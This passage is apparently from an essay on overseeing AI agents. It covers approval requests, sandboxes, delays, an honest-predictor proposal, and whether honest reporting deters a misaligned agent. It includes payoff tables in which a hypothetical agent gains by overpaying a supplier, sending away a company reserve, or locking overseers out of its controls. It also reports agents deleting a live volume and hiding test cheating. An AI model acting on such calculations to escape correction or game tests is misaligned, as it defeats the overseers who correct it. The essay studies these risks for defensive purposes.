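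In the flight example, asking was worth 8 because the user caught every mistake. If the user catches only 13.6% of them, asking is worth about −9.3. At 5% it is worth −11, the same as acting without asking, because the benefit of catching those few mistakes only offsets the time spent answering. Anthropic was making the case for replacing these requests with an automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so the true catch rates may be higher. But they would have to be much higher for such approval to be a dependable safeguard. If a mistake loses 200, the user has to catch more than 60% of mistakes for asking to be worth more than zero.

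Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of questions. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. A prompt may show the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on software practitioners' accounts of their own permission decisions, suggests that requests should show whether people can recover from the action. Someone who has clicked through forty harmless requests might then at least pause at one marked irreversible.

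Companies can reduce approval requests by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its mistakes can't affect anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut these requests by 84% in its coding agent. A sandbox helps only if someone has set it up correctly, and an agent that has to send emails or make payments can't do its whole job inside one.

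Agents can also ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent shows them but only 3% of the individual requests. The difference suggests that people read a question when it is rare and they can understand it, though the reason may be that plans contain more to disagree with.

### What the agent doesn't foresee

A plan covers only what the agent expects to do. Suppose an agent says it will install an update on ten computers and restart them, and the company agrees. On the seventh computer the disk is full, so the agent deletes some old backups to make room. Its statement was honest at the time, but the company never considered the backups. The agent at PocketOS probably couldn't have warned anyone at the start either, because according to PocketOS's owner, it decided to delete the volume only after it ran into a login problem.

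Agents often depart from their stated plans. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than they were asked to, while staying within the folders they were allowed to use. The company could tell its agent to ask again before any irreversible step that wasn't in the plan, but this works only if the agent notices that it has left the plan. It is safer to permit only the update and the restart, and have the software refuse everything else.

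Even an agent that sticks to its plan may not see the harm in it. If it is sure that the volume belongs to a test system, it has no doubts to disclose. In the calculation, an agent that puts its chance of a mistake at 0.1% will act without asking, but if the true chance is 10%, it should ask first. Companies can deal with this by requiring confirmation for certain actions, such as deleting a volume, however confident the agent is.

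They could also forbid actions that people can't undo. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that refuses any change it can't find an adequate way to undo. They ran six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average scores for completing tasks rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Weaker models often did better at the airline, perhaps because the gate stopped some of their mistakes, but gpt-oss-120b's score at the shop fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Customers sometimes want irreversible things done, and the scores show how much of this useful work a strict gate can block, though they don't measure how much harm it prevented.

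### Confirmation, delay or an honest predictor

Unlike a confirmation requirement, a delay lets the action go ahead if nobody responds. Suppose an agent wants to email a file to a client at 6 p.m. on Friday. If the company requires confirmation and nobody is there to give it, the email doesn't go out until Monday. If the company instead has the agent notify the manager and wait 30 minutes, the email goes out at 6.30 unless someone stops it.

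A delay is better for frequent actions that are usually right, because people need to respond only when something is wrong. It also extends the time in which an honest report is useful. Railway now waits 48 hours before it deletes a volume, which gives the owner a chance to read the agent's message and cancel. But the owner has to see the message in time, and the agent has to describe the action well enough for the owner to notice the mistake. For a rare action that could ruin someone, confirmation is safer because nothing happens if the person doesn't respond. Neither method suits an emergency in which waiting would cause the harm.

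A company could also use another AI system to judge each action, as Anthropic's automated check already does. It tries to block commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers, but Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) points out that users may have little or no control over an AI reviewer like this.

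Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero want the judge to be a different kind of system from the agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, with no goals and no ability to take actions. Before an agent acts, ordinary software uses this predictor to estimate how likely the action is to cause a particular harm and how likely that harm is if the agent does nothing. If the action raises the odds too much, the software blocks it and can fall back on a safer one. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch. If the patch raised the chance of an outage from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold, and the software would compare that rise with a preset limit.

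The predictor learns from text without learning to imitate the people who wrote it. Before training, software would turn a sentence such as "this patch is safe" into the statement that a certain company said so on a certain date. The predictor then has to estimate separately, from all the evidence, whether the patch is safe. Training rewards it for explaining a fixed collection of data and never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. If training rewarded predictions that led to good results, the predictor might learn to steer people instead of informing them.

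Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers don't depend on the effects they will have and are calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. This differs from an agent's honest report, which is about the agent's own conduct. A manager who asks an agent whether its plan is safe is relying on a system whose goals may favor carrying out the plan. The predictor is supposed to have no such goals.

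They also try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To help a harmful plan succeed, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, or be very wrong. They argue that very few possible predictors do this, and that nothing about training should favor them. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of accuracy, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share. If that share were at most one in a million and training could increase it at most a hundredfold, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

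The argument covers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. It excludes honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, which include some of the most common causes of concentrated harm. If the predictor mistakes a live database for a test copy, that one honest error is enough to let the deletion through. The predictor is also subject to the limit that Zhao and colleagues proved. If it sees only the first Sophia Silva, it can recommend caution about every cancellation or about none, but it can't pick out the cases with a second reservation without access to better records.

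*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises another objection, based on an earlier version of the proposal. A judge that is less capable than the agent can't reliably recognise everything harmful the agent might do. But if the judge is just as capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. This problem is serious when an agent tries to hide what it is doing, but it matters less for blunders, because recognising that a command deletes a live database takes far less skill than writing the software that uses it. Bengio and colleagues would also let ordinary software use the predictor to choose actions. This combination might eventually replace the untrusted agent, though they don't claim to have shown that it is safe.

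The proposal is still mostly a design, which specifies what the step that turns text into statements has to achieve but doesn't supply a finished method for it. If someone builds a good predictor, its main practical benefit may be to reduce requests for human approval enough that people review them properly. The client's email could go out at once if the file is a price list, after half an hour if it is a draft contract, and only with the manager's approval if it contains salaries. A manager who gets two such requests a week is much more likely to open the attachment than one who gets fifty a day.

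## Whether expecting to report restrains the agent

A manager may carefully read two approval requests a week, but the agent takes thousands of other actions without asking anyone. If the agent expects to report those actions honestly, it may avoid some of the harm they would otherwise cause, just as people often spend less when they know they will have to explain an expense to a colleague.

If people learn of each small misdeed and correct the agent, it gains little from a series of them, so it has a reason not to start. But if a single action would leave people unable to correct the agent, reporting it later does the agent no harm. If this argument is right, expecting to report restrains an agent mainly from diffuse harm, which people often have time to stop anyway.

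### What a misdeed gains and costs

Suppose a purchasing agent picked up its own aim during training, to increase one supplier's profits. It places ten orders a day with this supplier at normal prices. The supplier earns €10 on each, or €24,000 over a year of 240 working days. The agent could also overpay by €100 on every order. But it reports honestly each evening, so if it overpaid, the company would retrain it the next morning and the supplier would get no more orders. A day of overpaying would therefore bring the supplier an extra €1,000 but lose it €24,000 over the following year, so an agent that works this out will not overpay.

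Let n be the number of misdeeds before people correct the agent, g the agent's gain from each one, and L its loss from the correction, with g and L measured by the agent's own aim. The misdeeds are worthwhile to the agent only if ng > L. In this example, it would have to place more than 240 overpriced orders, which would take more than 24 working days. Expecting to report therefore deters the agent if the company acts on reports within a day, but not if the company takes 30 working days, even though the agent is equally honest in both cases.

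For a single action with gain G, let q be the chance that people can still correct the agent afterwards. The action is worthwhile if G > qL. This table assumes the company can't get its money back.

| What the agent does | Gain for the supplier | Expected loss through correction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overpays for one day | €1,000 | €24,000 | −€23,000 |
| Overpays for 30 working days | €30,000 | €24,000 | +€6,000 |
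| Sends the supplier the company's reserve | €500,000 | €24,000 | +€476,000 |
| Locks everyone out of its controls and overpays for a year | €240,000 | €0 | +€240,000 |

The company can still correct the agent after it has sent the reserve, but the correction takes away far less than the agent gained. Locking everyone out prevents the correction altogether. If the company retrains the agent at once whenever a lockout attempt fails, the attempt is still worthwhile for the agent when its chance of success is above about 9%.

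Faster correction can therefore give an agent that plans ahead a reason to behave well until it gets the chance to take one of the two grave actions. If the company cuts its response time from 30 working days to one, overpaying stops being worthwhile, but the grave actions are as attractive as before. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) discusses this worry, usually called a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well for a long time and pursues harmful goals once it is powerful enough.

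### What the comparison takes for granted

The comparison applies only to an agent that plans ahead, cares about being corrected and cannot choose silence.

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, defend something close to the first two assumptions. They argue that agents already adapt to obstacles, for example by moving work to the cloud when local hardware is slow, and that they would adapt to legal penalties too if these got in the way of their goals. The argument doesn't require agents to feel fear or pain. They also built an interactive simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives. But an agent that responds to incentives when they are spelled out may still not consider, in the middle of a task, that it will have to report afterwards.

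An agent has a reason to care about correction if it foresees that correction would change its goals and so keep it from achieving its present ones. But it then also has a reason to escape correction. An agent that doesn't mind being corrected has no reason to escape, but the prospect of correction doesn't deter it either.

Whether expecting to report restrains an agent also depends on what the agent counts as itself. Arbel and colleagues point out that if every conversation with a model pursues the same goals, ending one does little to hinder those goals, since the other conversations continue. A copy that runs for one job and then shuts down has nothing further to lose, unless it cares what later copies do.

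The assumption that an agent won't stay silent is false of many current agents. Redwood Research reports that they often don't mention their cheating, even to a user who would obviously want to know. Readers of the post on confessions by Barak and colleagues disagree about whether training could change this. One reader expects such training to help with blatant cheating, but not with harm that people would struggle to notice.

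Another reader, more hopeful, suggests that a model may already tend to report honestly everything it has done, and that training might strengthen this tendency until it prevails, even if the judge sometimes makes mistakes. The reply is that random mistakes would do little harm, but the judge's mistakes consistently favour what a person would believe, which is the problem the Alignment Research Center described. If the agent learns this, it can expect to keep quiet about the harm that people can't see, so expecting to report wouldn't restrain it from causing that harm.

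In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the trained model admitted nearly all its hidden objectives but carried them out as readily as before. This suggests that willingness to confess isn't enough by itself to restrain an agent. The results don't refute the argument, though, because the admission had no consequences in those tests.

Expecting to report a mistake can't directly deter an agent that doesn't see the mistake coming. The agent at PocketOS believed it was deleting something in a test environment, so it didn't think it was doing anything wrong that it would later have to report. At most, the prospect of correction could make an agent more careful in general. If an agent knows that one in a thousand of its deletions goes wrong, and it wants to avoid correction, it has a reason to check before deleting.

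### When paying afterwards fails to deter

Economists have studied a similar question. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares making injurers pay after an accident with regulating them beforehand. He names four factors that determine which works better: whether the authorities or the parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. His analysis is about people and firms, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

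Suppose a workshop owner has €50,000. Each year there is a 5% chance of a fire that would do €1,000,000 of damage to the neighbours, and a sprinkler system costing €10,000 a year would prevent it. The average damage is €50,000 a year, so the sprinklers are well worth buying. But the owner can never pay more than €50,000, so without sprinklers they pay an average of only €2,500 a year. If the neighbours sue only half the time, the average falls to €1,250. An owner who cares only about money won't buy the sprinklers.

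*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses cases in which injurers can't fully pay what a court orders. The obvious remedy is to require precautions such as sprinklers. Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. But regulators lack perfect information, and Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

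The purchasing agent is like the workshop owner. It can lose at most the €24,000 its aim would gain from continued work, so a later report can't deter it from an action that gains more. A payment limit, like the sprinkler rule, works regardless of what the agent has to lose. But for small decisions, the agent may know much more than its manager about what it is doing. Arbel and colleagues make a related point about a violent shop employee, who knows their own plans and can prevent the harm by not doing it, while the employer would have to watch everyone.

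An AI system, however, has no assets of its own, so a court can't make it pay even the first €50,000. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. It would hold the money and computing power that the agents need for their goals, and pay damages from these assets. They argue that agents with a lawful way to build up resources would have less to gain from going rogue, but accept that A-corps can't solve the whole problem.

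In the payoff comparison, an A-corp raises L, because the agents have more to lose. It may also raise G, since an agent with a large budget can do more in one action. Arbel and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that the law could allow an A-corp's assets to be monitored and confiscated, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue one. These measures would help against an agent that needs months to build up its power, but not much against one that can do all its damage in a minute. An A-corp with €1 million that could gain €50 million from one crime would also be judgment-proof, like the workshop owner.

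People can also retrain an AI system to change its aims, whereas a court can't remove a workshop owner's wish to save money. If the company could reliably train the purchasing agent to treat all suppliers alike, it wouldn't need to deter the agent from favoring some of them. Deterrence matters most when people don't know about an agent's unwanted aim or can't remove it.

The analogy is harder to apply to copies. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) notes that punishing Claude won't deter Qwen, a different company's model. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with the twins Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna won't deter her. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything Betty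 does.

Honest reports would stop Anna from taking the blame for Betty, but Anna could still commit the next misdeed herself, admit it and accept the consequences while Betty enjoys the proceeds. Similarly, suppose a hundred copies of the purchasing agent share its aim and each expects to bring the supplier €24,000. If the company retrains only the copy that confesses, the copies together lose 1% of the €2.4 million they expected to bring the supplier. To deter them, the company has to retrain every copy, including those that did nothing wrong.

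### Rewarding or penalising the admission

A company that wants both honest reports and good behaviour has to decide whether to penalise an agent for what it admits. Penalties teach the agent to conceal, but without them, expecting to report no longer deters it. OpenAI's confession training doesn't penalise admissions, and Barak and colleagues compare it to an anonymous tip line that lets informants keep what they gained from the offence.

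In the hard programming task described earlier, an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes them 50% of the time. The table shows the average score if the judge accepts a true report from the model 90% of the time and a false denial of using the trick 60% of the time. Passing the tests and having the report accepted are each worth one point.

| What the model does | If admitting the trick costs nothing | If admitting it cancels the points for the answer |
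| --- | --- | --- |
| Tries honestly and says so | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Uses the trick and admits it | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Uses the trick and denies it | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Training favours a model that cheats and admits it if admissions carry no penalty, and one that cheats and lies about it if admissions cancel the points. An honest attempt at the task doesn't score best in either case, though the developers at least learn about the cheating when admissions aren't penalised.

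### Pilots who report their own lapses

American aviation has dealt with this problem among people for half a century. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the agency's Aviation Safety Reporting System to a crash in December 1974. A crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

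The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme and had NASA receive the reports. The FAA recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA.

The current terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it imposes neither a fine nor a suspension if:

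- the person broke the rule inadvertently;
- the case involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that the person lacks the necessary competence;
- the FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person proves that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they noticed it or should have noticed it.

NASA also removes the names from reports, and the FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone, except for reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on to the authorities with the reporter's name. A pilot who reports a deliberate shortcut doesn't qualify for the waiver, but the FAA can't use the report against them. It can punish the pilot only if it learns of the shortcut from another source, so reporting rarely makes matters worse for the pilot.

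This seems to encourage reporting. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month at the start and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA now puts the usual monthly number above 10,000 and the total above 2.3 million. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* acknowledges that pilots often file to get the waiver.

The evidence that the reports make flying safer is weaker. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts about hazards, roughly one for every 280 reports, and says the reports contributed to several safety rules. But it says the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable", and its *ASRS Database Online* notes that NASA doesn't verify the reports. A rise in reports could come from more mistakes or from more willingness to admit them. Similarly, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025), a fall in reports to a similar programme might have reflected better safety or just lower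 participation.

There is also little reason to think the waiver makes pilots more careful. It covers inadvertent lapses, and its main purpose is to let others learn from them. It excludes accidents, so an honest report doesn't earn forgiveness if the lapse ended in a crash.

AI agents differ from pilots in several ways that weaken the analogy. Unlike a pilot facing suspension, an agent has no livelihood, licence or savings to protect. NASA can remove the pilot's name because it wants to improve procedures for everyone, whereas a company that wants to retrain an agent needs to know which model made the mistake. The five-year condition is also hard to apply to copies. If a thousand copies make the same inadvertent mistake in the same hour, the company could count it as one lapse or a thousand. Whoever decides whether an agent acted inadvertently would also need evidence beyond its own explanation,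 since agents often explain their motives unreliably.

Developers could still copy the separation between reports and punishment by never showing the model's confession to the people or software that look for cheating, and by cancelling the answer's points only when this independent check finds the trick. Admitting the trick then always scores 0.3 points more than denying it. The honest attempt scores best if the check catches more than 80% of tricks. If developers also deduct a point for every trick they catch, catching 27% is enough, but a check that often mistakes honest work for cheating would then do more damage.

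A more honest version of the same model might serve as such a check. Anthropic has speculated about using one to help decide rewards in training. Developers would then penalise the original model while relying on the honesty of the other version. The original might still learn tricks that the more honest version doesn't recognise.

### Correction without punishment

A company can also try to avoid the choice by correcting the agent without punishing it. The difference between the two is fairly clear for a pilot, who can be sent on a refresher course instead of being suspended. It is less clear for an AI system, because developers often correct a habit by giving it a lower reward, which is also how they would penalise it. An agent that wants to keep its aim also loses just as much from retraining whether or not anyone means it as a punishment.

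A milder correction gives the agent much less reason to hide what it has done. After a day of overpaying, the purchasing agent could protect €24,000 by keeping quiet if the company would otherwise retrain it. If the company would only recover the €1,000 and have its software refuse inflated prices, keeping quiet would protect just €1,000.

But the milder correction also deters less. If the company always recovers the money, the agent neither gains nor loses by overpaying. If the company fails to recover it in one case out of ten, a day of overpaying gains the agent €100 on average, so the agent has a reason to try. With retraining, the same attempt would have cost the agent about €24,000.

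Correcting honest mistakes without punishing them avoids the dilemma. An agent that deleted the wrong folder by accident wasn't trying to gain anything, so the company loses no deterrent by forgiving it, and the agent has little to fear from telling the truth. The same is true of an agent that has a bad habit but doesn't mind losing it. If an agent plans to keep its aim, the company can reduce the temptation to hide small misdeeds, but it can't make a €500,000 transfer unattractive by promising leniency or threatening punishment.
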